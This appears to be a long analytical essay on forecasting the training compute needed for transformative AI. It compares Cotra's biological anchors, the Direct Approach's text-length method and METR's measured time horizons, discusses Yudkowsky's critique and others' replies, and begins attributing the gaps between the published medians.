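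A shortage of text could push developers back towards larger models. Compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text, so *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, studies how to train a model when data is fixed and compute is unlimited. Simply repeating the data and adding parameters led to overfitting, but with a penalty on large parameter values about 30 times stronger than usual, loss kept falling as the models grew. A developer in that position would use many parameters and little data, as the brain does, and would need more compute to reach a given loss than the 3 × 10^32 FLOP calculation assumes.

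## Comparing horizon length with text length

Cotra's framework and the Direct Approach both include a length that seems to represent how far ahead a transformative system has to think. In Cotra's formula, it is the effective horizon length, H, in subjective seconds. In Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach, it is the k-performance a transformative model would need, which is how much text a judge reads before spotting the machine. Both are longer for harder work, but they are different quantities, and an error in the text length changes the estimate far more than an error in the horizon length.

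### Feedback in training and clues in finished text

H describes how a model learns. It measures how much experience is needed to tell whether a small change to the model helped. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes Cotra's full definition, which gives several reasons why H might be long. Feedback may be rare or unreliable, an action's consequences may take time to appear, luck may obscure the results, and the situations that matter most may not come up often.

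Text length describes how closely a finished model's writing resembles people's, and it doesn't depend on how often the model got feedback during training. In the Direct Approach's default case, the model has to pass for human for about 21,000 tokens, but it trains by predicting one token at a time and gets feedback on each. A person reading four words per second takes about a fifth of a second per token, so this model's effective horizon could be under a second. The horizon may be longer in practice because some patterns, such as keeping a character's description consistent through a novel, affect few tokens and take more data to learn.

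At the same reading speed, 21,000 tokens (nearly 16,000 words) take about 66 minutes, or roughly 4,000 seconds, to read. Cotra's scale runs from 1 second to about 32 years, and 4,000 seconds is towards the bottom of its medium band. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the text length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, or about 6 minutes to 12 hours of reading.

This conversion doesn't mean that the Direct Approach assumes a medium horizon, because a text that takes an hour to read could report six months of full-time research. That is about 3.6 million seconds of work, which falls in the long band. Converting a one-year horizon into text gives an even stranger result. Someone reading without stopping for a year would get through about 170 million tokens. By the default formula, training a model to pass for human over that much text would take about 10^60 FLOP, whereas Cotra's median for horizons centred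 on one year is 10^38 FLOP.

### How each length affects the estimate

In Cotra's formula, F × H × K × P^α, a longer horizon makes each data point take longer to process but doesn't change the model's size or the number of data points. A horizon ten times as long therefore requires ten times as much compute, an increase of one OOM.

In the Direct Approach, a longer text changes the model itself. The divergence a model must reach is

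divergence ≈ 1.76 × slowdown factor / k

where k is the required text length. A judge with ten times as much text has ten times as much evidence, so the divergence per token has to be ten times smaller. In the cheapest training run, the limited number of parameters and the limited data each account for a fixed share of the divergence. The terms A/N^α and B/D^β must therefore both shrink tenfold. Solving for N and D gives

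N ∝ (k / slowdown factor)^(1/α)

D ∝ (k / slowdown factor)^(1/β)

C = 6 × N × D ∝ (k / slowdown factor)^(1/α + 1/β)

With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the power is 2.9 + 3.6, or about 6.5. Making the text ten times as long takes roughly 870 times as many parameters and 3,700 times as many training tokens, so compute rises by 6.5 OOMs. The 2024 refit of the scaling law has exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which lower the power to about 5.6.

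The table keeps the slowdown factor at its median of 53 and varies only the text length.

| Text length (tokens) | Reading time | Compute, published law (FLOP) | Compute, 2024 refit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (low end of the interval) | 6 minutes | 2.5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 5,600 (a typical paper) | 18 minutes | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 21,000 (median) | 66 minutes | 10^35 | 3 × 10^32 |
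| 222,000 (high end of the interval) | 12 hours | 5 × 10^41 | 1.5 × 10^38 |

The interval for text length alone spans about 13 OOMs of compute under the published law and 11.5 under the refit. If the same reading times were used as horizons in Cotra's formula, the compute estimates would span only two OOMs. Even using the length of nearly four typical papers instead of one changes the Direct Approach's estimate by more than three OOMs.

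A larger slowdown factor lowers the requirement by the same power, because only the ratio of text length to slowdown matters. (Barnett and Besiroglu write in one sentence of their report that k-performance falls as the slowdown rises, but it rises in their chart, which is correct.) Raising the slowdown from about 10, the 15th percentile of the staff poll, to 290, the 85th, lowers the requirement from about 7 × 10^39 FLOP to 2 × 10^30. With the refit, the requirement falls from about 3 × 10^36 to 2 × 10^28.

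The default ratio of text length to slowdown is 21,000 tokens divided by 53, or about 400 tokens. Doubling both would leave the compute estimate unchanged, so the estimate depends on this ratio, which is roughly a minute's worth of text. That is hard to interpret as a measure of how far ahead a scientist plans.

### Why the horizon might be long

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how much practice models need. OpenAI's model for Dota, a team strategy game, practised for 7,000 subjective years. A transformative model couldn't practise that much for every new skill. Whether it automated a wide range of jobs or sped up research, it would meet problems that weren't in its training data, and Cotra thinks it would have to learn roughly as efficiently as a person.

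She doubts that researchers could write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. The standard algorithm, gradient descent, had been in use for decades without a dramatic improvement in how much data it needs. She thinks developers would more likely have to use gradient descent to find a model that has its own, better way of learning, a process called meta-learning. To see which of two similar models learns better, developers have to let both learn something, and if the skill takes months to learn, the comparison takes months of subjective time.

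Evolution probably had to do something similar, so Cotra uses the length of a generation as a simple default for H. Even dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep. Cotra acknowledges that the true value of H could be much lower.

She imagines two ways to train a model over such a horizon. Many copies of the model could compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years each. Or a model could work on a novel or a theorem for a few subjective years, which would perhaps take a few hours of real time, before a person judged the result.

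### Why it might be short

Training on prediction gives a model feedback at almost every step. If this training also teaches concepts that transfer to other work, the model may need very little extra training on long tasks. Nearly all the computation would then go to training at the shortest horizon.

Developers can also reward actions that are likely to pay off later, without waiting to see whether they do. Small children mostly want immediate approval, but adults can give it for homework and tooth-brushing, whose benefits come much later. Similarly, a model could learn by imitating experts or from their judgements of its individual steps.

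Developers could also break long problems into short ones. People can usually explain a decision, such as selling a company, as a series of small steps. Developers could train a model on such steps, chain many of them together to reach a decision, and then train the model to produce that decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved in roughly this way, by learning to match the results of its own longer searches.

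Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones without special training. A large model that learned to add numbers of increasing length would probably learn the rules of arithmetic, and could then add numbers longer than any it had seen. A skill with a long horizon may also be simple enough to learn from very few examples. Cotra imagines a model that must learn to control a complicated body and then discover that it gets a reward for moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to control the body is hard, but feedback comes quickly. Feedback on which way to go comes slowly, but that skill is easy to learn. If training needed one example of choosing a direction for every 10,000 examples of movement, the average horizon would be about two steps.

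A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's model became a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its quick reactions in fights made up for mediocre strategy. This suggests that a short horizon may be enough for tasks where speed can compensate for weak planning, but it is less clear what would compensate for it in scientific research.

Cotra expected these methods to take years of practical development and thought they were more likely to bring H down to minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. This makes later successes harder to use as evidence about her estimate, because a technique that shortened the horizon in 2026 may count as algorithmic progress rather than as proof that the horizon was short with 2020 algorithms.

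### Training with a mixture of horizons

Most training teaches several skills at once, and the average horizon depends on how much data each skill needs. The average stays short if prediction dominates, but if even 1% of the data must have a horizon of three years, the average is at least 11 days.

Cotra also considers a middle case, in which a fraction q of the data has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains has the next shortest, and so on. With ten horizons, each ten times longer than the last and the longest at a billion seconds, the average horizon depends heavily on q. She gives the results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, and the results for the other two values come from the same calculation. The last column uses the rough rule of H × 10^30 FLOP.

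| q | Average horizon | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 10^38 |
| 0.5 | 25 days | 2 × 10^36 |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 9 × 10^32 |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 9 × 10^30 |

When q is 0.8, only about one data point in two million has the longest horizon, but these points account for more than half of the average. The average therefore depends heavily on whether a transformative model needs any examples that take decades of subjective time, and roughly how many. We can't determine this from what most of the training consists of.

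Cotra was initially most sympathetic to the view that long horizons dominate but ended up very uncertain. She thought different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement among the people she had talked to.

### Measured time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures another length, based on how long tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. It fits a curve to each model's success rate against the time the tasks took people. The model's time horizon is the task time at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The longest time horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

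By early 2026, models were close to the limit of what these tasks could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has stated since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

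METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

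A time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long a model works or plans. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. By METR's formal definition, the human testers had a time horizon of only about an hour. The AI Futures Project attributes this to people giving up on artificial tasks they had little reason to finish.

Time horizons still provide some evidence about H. Suppose a model had to train with an effective horizon of 12 hours to do 12-hour tasks. For a model with 10^11 parameters, fewer than GPT-3 has, and the usual figure of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, Cotra's formula gives about 10^29 FLOP for training. That is thousands of times the computation used to train GPT-4 and far more than any company could have used by early 2026. So either models learn to do long tasks mostly from shorter signals, as the case for short horizons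 predicts, or the formula greatly overstates the data they need.

This doesn't settle whether a model can learn a new job over several months. METR compares its tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do with little background, and most have a clear result that a program can check. The November results also fit the case for long horizons. Developers have made rapid progress with reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics, where checking is easy, but the method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

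The measurements provide little evidence about the text length that TAI would need, because a model can complete a task without passing for human, and vice versa.

### How time horizons grow with compute

Whitfill and colleagues found that within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the time horizon grew roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power of about 0.45. A tenfold longer time horizon therefore takes about 160 times as much compute, or 2.2 OOMs.

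| Length made ten times longer | What it measures | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon length | Experience per learning signal | 1 OOM |
| Time horizon | Human working time on tasks a model can do | About 2.2 OOMs |
| Text length | Text a judge needs to identify the model | 5.6 to 6.5 OOMs |

If people produced text at a steady rate, they would write ten times as much in a task that took ten times as long. Doing longer tasks would then take much less extra compute than imitating longer texts, which fits the idea that the Direct Approach gives an upper bound. But this is only suggestive, because the time horizons come from software tasks and the scaling law comes from general internet text.

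The middle figure also rests on limited data, with only 30 data points from two model families, spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. Many of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks. The lines levelled off for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues thought this might be because Llama models of every size were trained on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this improved the fit.

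Equal ratios of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) also found that errors in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though these errors changed the doubling time by less than 10%. With a slope of 0.45, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about 0.8 OOMs of compute.

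To turn this relationship into a compute requirement, a forecaster has to choose what time horizon would be enough. METR suggested one month, or 167 working hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. A straight line from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would reach one month with about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute. One expert consulted by the AI Futures Project thought AI would need a horizon of about six weeks to match human coders, with an 80% interval from 16 to 4,000 hours. On the same line, that interval spans more than five OOMs of effective compute. Another forecaster's range extended to 1,200 years, because he wasn't sure how well METR's tasks represent real work.

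The AI Futures Project used a required time horizon to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a narrower target than TAI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his required horizon from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. On Whitfill and colleagues' slope, that change lowers the compute requirement by about one OOM.

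However, the slope may not stay constant. The AI Futures Project argues that people handle long projects by planning, remembering and dividing the work into smaller goals, and that these skills apply to projects of any length. A model that mastered them might go from one-year projects to thousand-year projects with little extra compute. Cotra makes essentially the same argument about breaking up long problems. Fithian's curve is close to a straight line above 30 minutes, so it doesn't yet show longer tasks getting easier in this way.

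Performance on real work could also be much worse than the tests suggest. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and general computer use. It found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but their lengths differed greatly between domains. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

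*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from a general capability index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research work inside their companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap may come from the index or from workplace tasks that were impossible to complete, two objections that Naam addresses. If the gap is real and the same slope applies, reaching a given time horizon on real work would take over three orders of magnitude more compute than reaching it on METR's tests.

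In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) came to prefer setting the compute requirement for an Automated Coder by how much AI speeds up software engineers. They said it was unclear which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were relying heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

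## Weighing biological analogy against empirical extrapolation

Cotra starts from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence, and estimates what it would take to train a machine of similar power. Barnett and Besiroglu start from hundreds of training runs and extrapolate the trend in their loss. The brain shows that about 10^15 FLOP/s can be enough for general intelligence, but one example can't show whether a machine would need far less or far more. The trend has many data points, but none near the scale being estimated. Hoffmann's Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The Direct Approach's original estimate of 10^35 FLOP is 11 orders of magnitude higher, and the corrected estimate of 3 × 10^32 is almost nine orders higher.

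The brain is a useful guide only if we know, within a few orders of magnitude, how a model's use of computation compares with the brain's. Extrapolating from existing models requires the scaling law to hold at sizes nobody has tried and the chosen loss to correspond to the ability we care about.

### Yudkowsky's case against biological estimates

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a fictional dialogue with past and present forecasters, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how biology's use of computation compares with AI's. He says the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but know almost nothing about the third. They can learn from biology only how much computation evolution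 needed, using methods very different from ours.

Yudkowsky's main analogy is with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI needs 20 watts, or that it will arrive once we can supply a computer with that much power. Neurons use energy to pump ions and chips use it to switch transistors, so there is no reason for the totals to match. He thinks comparing computation is just as futile, and that it seems more reasonable only because we know less about how brains and future AI systems use computation than about how they use energy.

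Yudkowsky gives several historical cases. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In 2001, the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to match in 2023. Around 2006, someone online added up the computation of all the brains that led to modern humans, got about 10^43 operations (Yudkowsky remembers only that the exponent was in the forties), and concluded that AI was a long way off. This person thought Moravec had chosen the wrong biological quantity. Yudkowsky sees Cotra's report as another attempt to fix the method by changing the quantity.

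A computer performing the 10^13 operations per second that Moravec estimated would need about 8,000 years to train PaLM, which was still well short of human-level AI. Moravec had little reason to expect this in 1988, when a programmer typically wrote a chess program and ran it without a long and expensive training phase. His estimate failed because the method of building AI changed, so better neuroscience would not have helped.

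However, Moravec expected AI too early, while Yudkowsky thinks Cotra expects it too late. Scott Alexander points out in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the dispute, that this makes Yudkowsky's case harder, because he has to argue that Cotra's forecast is wrong in the opposite direction.

Yudkowsky's first reason for thinking so is that brains are inefficient. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times per second, so anything we recognise at a glance takes at most about 100 steps in sequence. A chip can perform a billion steps in sequence each second. It can also imitate many slow processors working side by side, but slow processors can't generally imitate a fast one. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy physics allows for its computation, but he has just argued that we can learn little from energy comparisons about how much computation AI needs.

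His second reason is that knowledge mostly accumulates. He estimates that the discovery of gradient descent had already reduced the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude from the evolutionary figure of 10^43. He expects later discoveries to bring it closer to the amount needed to run a single brain.

This second reason affects the date of TAI more than the compute requirement, because an invention in 2040 doesn't change how much compute TAI would take with 2020 algorithms. Yudkowsky doubts that converting a requirement to a later year's algorithms can account for a completely new method. Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a given task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky finds two implications of this unbelievable: that someone could have matched GPT-2 using only 2017 methods and about twice the compute, and that someone could have played Go at a professional level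 using 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

Alexander reports a partial answer from Mark Xu, who suggested that each algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. Some of Paul Christiano's figures on computer chess fit this. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, but the old algorithms couldn't reach the standard of 2015 with any realistic amount of compute. An estimate of the compute required "with 2020 algorithms" therefore makes sense only if the performance of those algorithms would keep improving up to that amount of compute.

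### Karnofsky's bounds and Alexander's verdict

Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote her report there, agrees with many of the criticisms. He thinks TAI almost certainly won't come from the single, brute-force training run whose cost she estimates. He expects narrow systems to become gradually broader as companies use them, collect more data and improve the designs. He also says her framework leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, such as the difficulty of setting up realistic training tasks. Unlike a climate model, her framework doesn't try to include every major influence and predict a particular value.

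Karnofsky uses the anchors to set bounds. He asks how surprising it would be if developers could afford a given amount of computation and still hadn't built TAI. On Cotra's projections, by 2060 they could train models ten times the size of the brain on tasks that each take a huge amount of computation. He would be mildly surprised if that and 40 years of other progress weren't enough to produce TAI. Mild surprise would normally mean a 60 to 65% probability of TAI by then, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks the burden of proof is on people who predict something so dramatic. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he still calls Cotra's framework the forecast he finds most informative.

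An upper bound based on the brain doesn't require AI to use computation as the brain does. In a comment quoted in *Biological Anchors*, Vanessa Kosoy argues that if researchers always find the best algorithm for the compute they have, they will match the brain by the time they have as much compute as it uses, or sooner if the brain's algorithm isn't the best. Carl Shulman offers some support for this assumption about researchers by noting that compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than the number of people working on AI, and that more compute lets them try more ideas. This is evidence about AI research, which the brain's biology can't provide.

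Alexander also quotes Karnofsky's answer to the comparison with watts. Karnofsky would take a forecast based on energy seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more energy and had reached roughly insect-like abilities at an insect's energy use, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation meets these conditions. This is a good reason to prefer computation to watts, but it relies mainly on experience with AI, so the biological method needs empirical trends even to justify its choice of unit.

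Yudkowsky doubts that Cotra's figure is a bound at all, because her kind of model might not reach human-level intelligence at any size. He expected the GPT design to stop improving soon after GPT-3. The imaginary Open Philanthropy in his dialogue replies that if the design might never work, her estimate isn't an upper bound, but it isn't predictably too high either. He concedes this and separates his two claims: biological estimates provide very little evidence about when AI will arrive, and Cotra's dates seem too late based on his own model. Language models have since improved well past the point where he expected them to stall, although developers also improved their data and methods.

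Alexander slightly favours the report, mainly because of Shulman's argument and evidence that human inventions are usually within a few orders of magnitude of their natural counterparts. He says only that he does "not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". The report's conclusion was already close to what he believed, so it gave him little reason to change his mind.

### From kidneys to neural networks

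The evidence about human inventions is Christiano's comparison of technology with nature. Cotra used it when she set the model's computation at ten times the brain's. Alexander reprints the table, and some of its entries are below.

| Technology | Compared with nature | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | 1,000 times worse | Energy use |
| Artificial heart | 10 to 100 times worse | Energy use |
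| Solar panel | 10 times better | Efficiency |
| Solar panel | 10,000 times worse | Time to repay the energy cost of making it |
| V100 chip | 10 to 100 times worse | FLOP/s per watt |
| V100 chip | 10,000 times worse | Energy cost of making it |
| Light sensor | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse | Performance for the power it uses |

The results depend heavily on what Christiano measured. Solar panels alone span five orders of magnitude. Alexander notes that the results also depend on the year, since solar panels were several orders of magnitude worse a few decades ago and may overtake plants in a few more. The selection of examples probably also makes engineers look better than they are. An artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the real one would often be useless, so few people try to make one and it never appears in the table.

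The manufacturing figures are even harder to apply to AI. Christiano often converted a product's price into energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. A $15,000 dialysis machine shared by 15 patients therefore counts as 20,000 kilowatt-hours per patient, compared with about 0.2 kilowatt-hours for growing a kidney. Most of the machine's price pays for things other than energy, including wages and licences, and Christiano reduced the gap somewhat to allow for this. Cotra raised the lifetime anchor a thousandfold partly because of the manufacturing gap.

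None of the entries measures how many operations a learning algorithm needs to reach a given ability. The chip comparison comes closest, but it assumes a figure for the brain's FLOP/s and calculates how much power a chip needs to match it. The result measures the energy efficiency of chips, while Cotra's adjustment is supposed to describe the quality of AI designs.

David Schneider-Joseph made a similar objection in 2026, quoted in *Open Thread 422* on Alexander's blog. He argued that most of these comparisons had little to do with the machine learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Inventing the Transformer, for example, doesn't make dialysis machines more efficient. The chip comparison does change over time, since a V100 does thousands of times more computation per watt than an ordinary processor did in 2000, but that improvement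 came from better hardware, so it doesn't weaken his objection.

He describes Cotra's estimate as 2.5 OOMs worse than the brain, give or take one. This is the middle of the range that Christiano considered typical, but her formula uses only one OOM. Using 2.5 instead would raise the three anchors based on a brain-sized network by 2.7 OOMs, because the larger model also needs more data. The objection applies equally to both figures.

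It also weakens the link between Cotra's estimate and 2020. If the same evidence would have justified the same adjustment in 2000 or 2040, we can't use it to judge how good the designs of 2020 were. Her comparison of that year's models with animals is more relevant, but it is very loose. Alexander asks in what sense AlphaStar is as impressive as a honeybee: "Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?" Her data rule does come from machine learning of the period, so the estimate still has some connection to 2020.

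### Can a trend do better?

Cotra decided against extrapolating AI performance directly because researchers had no agreed measure of performance. Barnett addressed this by using loss, which developers can measure for any language model. The Direct Approach then decides what level of loss corresponds to TAI by assuming that a model is competent if its output is indistinguishable from a human's.

With a perfect scaling law, we could calculate how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, but we still wouldn't know which loss is low enough for TAI. A law that Yudkowsky proposes in a joke aimed at Moravec has the same limitation. Under this law, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, we couldn't use it to predict the date of the disaster, because we don't know the minimum IQ today.

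Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who makes a similar mistake when predicting when people will build ships that can travel through space. The scientist notices that the Moon already does. The longest ship in 1858 is about 200 metres long, and ship length doubles every 18 years. Taking the Moon to be 350 kilometres across (about a tenth of its true size), the scientist calculates that ships will be as large as the Moon in 2052 and will then be able to fly. The example combines a natural anchor with a measured trend, but the result is still worthless because a ship's size doesn't determine whether it can travel through space.

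Loss is a better guide than ship length, because language models have become more useful as their loss has fallen. But the relationship is loose, since reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o at about the same pretraining loss. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that letting models compute for longer when they answer also changed how ability grows with training. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so longer runs can't replace many orders of magnitude of training. These methods could account for a few years of progress and still make little difference over ten orders of magnitude. They also don't undermine the Direct Approach's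 upper bound, which requires only that a low enough loss would be sufficient.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the scaling laws have mostly held since 2020, in the sense that progress has stayed fairly predictable. That is not enough for the Direct Approach, because its estimates depend on the laws' exact constants. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann's published formula predicts a loss of 1.94 nats per token and the corrected one predicts 1.97, a difference of less than 2%. At the Direct Approach's default target, the two formulas' compute requirements differ by a factor of about 400. A scaling law that is very accurate for existing models can therefore still be a poor guide to the compute needed for TAI.

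Extrapolation is clearly the better method over one or two orders of magnitude of computation, because developers can soon check the prediction and correct the formula, but it loses much of this advantage over ten. The brain is then useful mainly as an existence proof that general intelligence doesn't require an impossibly large computer, something no trend in loss can show. It is therefore better evidence for a rough bound on the computation needed than for a median estimate.

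### What the methods have in common

Agreement between two methods is most persuasive when they can't easily be wrong for the same reason. Biological analogy and empirical extrapolation overlap more than their descriptions suggest.

| Estimate | Use of the brain | Use of machine learning trends | Main judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Sets the model's size | Set the amount of training data | Horizon length, adjustment from brain to model, weights |
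| Barnett and Besiroglu | None in the formula | Set both model size and data | Text length, slowdown factor |
| Davidson | Through Cotra's median | Through Cotra's median, and as evidence about the gap | Gap between easy and hard tasks |
| Kokotajlo | Guides some of the five projects | Suggest that larger models would keep improving | Whether any project would work |

Cotra and Barnett both assume that patterns seen in much smaller language models will hold for enormous ones. If networks stopped improving at large sizes, both estimates would be too low. Davidson's 10^36 FLOP and Kokotajlo's 10^35 are not independent evidence for Cotra's median, because both forecasters started from it.

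The forecasters also knew each other's work. Cotra gave detailed feedback on Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to her report. Epoch AI later polled its own staff for the text length and slowdown factor in the Direct Approach. Guesses from such a small community are hard to treat as independent, even if nobody adjusted their answers to match hers.

Averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty very little if their errors are highly correlated. Suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of about 2.1 orders of magnitude. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 2.8.

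*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* makes the same criticism of averaging within Cotra's report. If five rough guesses are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel when the guesses are multiplied, and the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. The errors don't cancel this way if one guess is wildly wrong or if all five come from the same faulty reasoning. The post argues that the evolution anchor, with its enormous population of nematodes, should have cast doubt on the other anchors too. That seems unfair, since a very high figure can be a reasonable upper limit even if it is little guide to the median. But the post is right that giving weight to several anchors can't correct a mistake they share.

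Agreement about dates is even weaker evidence. Alexander noticed that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, as did a survey of AI experts. He wondered whether this was because they were all close to the truth or because people tend to arrive at answers that sound reasonable. Exponential growth in compute also makes the dates cluster. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, two compute requirements that differ by a factor of three million would be met only about 12 years apart.

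### Telling a ceiling from a central estimate

Whether a figure is really an upper bound depends on what it measures. If it measures the computation needed for one particular way to build TAI, it is an upper bound provided that way works, since a more efficient way would only lower the requirement. It also matters how the author got from the upper bound to a central estimate. Epoch AI uses an explicit five-sevenths rule, while Cotra uses judgement. According to *Biological Anchors*, she thought a mixture of interacting systems was more likely than one giant training run and saw the giant run as a useful upper bound. She also found reasons to treat it as a lower bound, so she compromised by making it her central estimate.

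The compromise can be reasonable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough for the giant run, and an independent 20% chance that it would be enough for some other route. The chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%, so 10^35 is no longer the median. If the distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, the median falls to about 10^34. But if there is also a 20% chance that the giant run would fail at any size, its chance of success at 10^35 falls from 50% to 40%. The combined chance is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52%, which puts 10^35 close to the median. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a forecaster has to consider both corrections. Correcting only for routes that need less computation makes the estimate too low, while ignoring those routes means reporting a ceiling as a median.

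An estimate is also more useful as an upper bound if its author is well above 50% confident that the stated amount would be enough. Cotra gives about even odds that 10^35 FLOP would be enough, but 90% for the evolution anchor's 10^41, so 10^41 is much closer to her upper bound. Kokotajlo gave 80 to 90% for 10^35, so that figure is nearly an upper bound for him.

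## Attributing the gap between the medians

With 2020 algorithms, the central estimates run from 3 × 10^29 to 10^36 FLOP, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude. The table converts estimates with later baseline years to 2020 algorithms using a yearly efficiency gain of 3×. The ranges cover the middle two-thirds of each distribution, rounded to the nearest order of magnitude. Barnett is the only forecaster who gave a standard deviation. The ranges for Cotra and Davidson use the four-OOM approximation for each anchor, and those for the Direct Approach reflect only the staff's guesses about text length and the slowdown factor.

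| Estimate | Figure (FLOP) | Middle two-thirds | Target | Centre or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 3 × 10^29 | Not published | TAI, from any mixture of systems | Centre |
| Direct Approach, corrected formula, adjusted | 2 × 10^31 | 10^27 to 10^36 | Human-like scientific text | Bound lowered to a centre |
| Direct Approach, published formula, adjusted | 10^33 | 10^28 to 10^38 | Human-like scientific text | Bound lowered to a centre |
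| Direct Approach, corrected formula | 3 × 10^33 | 10^27 to 10^39 | Human-like scientific text | Soft upper bound |
| Barnett | 3 × 10^33 | 10^30 to 10^36 | World output 30% above its previous peak | Centre |
| Cotra | 10^35 | 10^30 to 10^43 | One transformative model | Centre, but partly a bound |
| Direct Approach, published formula | 9 × 10^35 | 10^29 to 10^43 | Human-like scientific text | Soft upper bound |
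| Davidson | 10^36 | 10^30 to 10^42 | All cognitive tasks | Centre |

We can find out where a gap comes from by starting with one estimate and changing its assumptions one at a time until we reach another.

### From the brain to the Direct Approach

Cotra's median comes from a mixture of anchors, so the first step is to replace it with her central case for medium horizons, which later steps can modify. The second step replaces her nine-hour horizon with a single token. This changes only the length of each data point, because a model with her 3 × 10^14 parameters, training at a reading speed of four words per second, would use almost exactly 10^16 FLOP per second by the 6ND rule, which matches her figure.

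| Change | OOMs | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's median | | 10^35 |
| Use only the central medium-horizon case | +0.3 | 2 × 10^35 |
| Give feedback on every token, not every nine hours | −5.2 | 1.2 × 10^30 |
| Train on 20 tokens per parameter | +1.0 | 1.1 × 10^31 |
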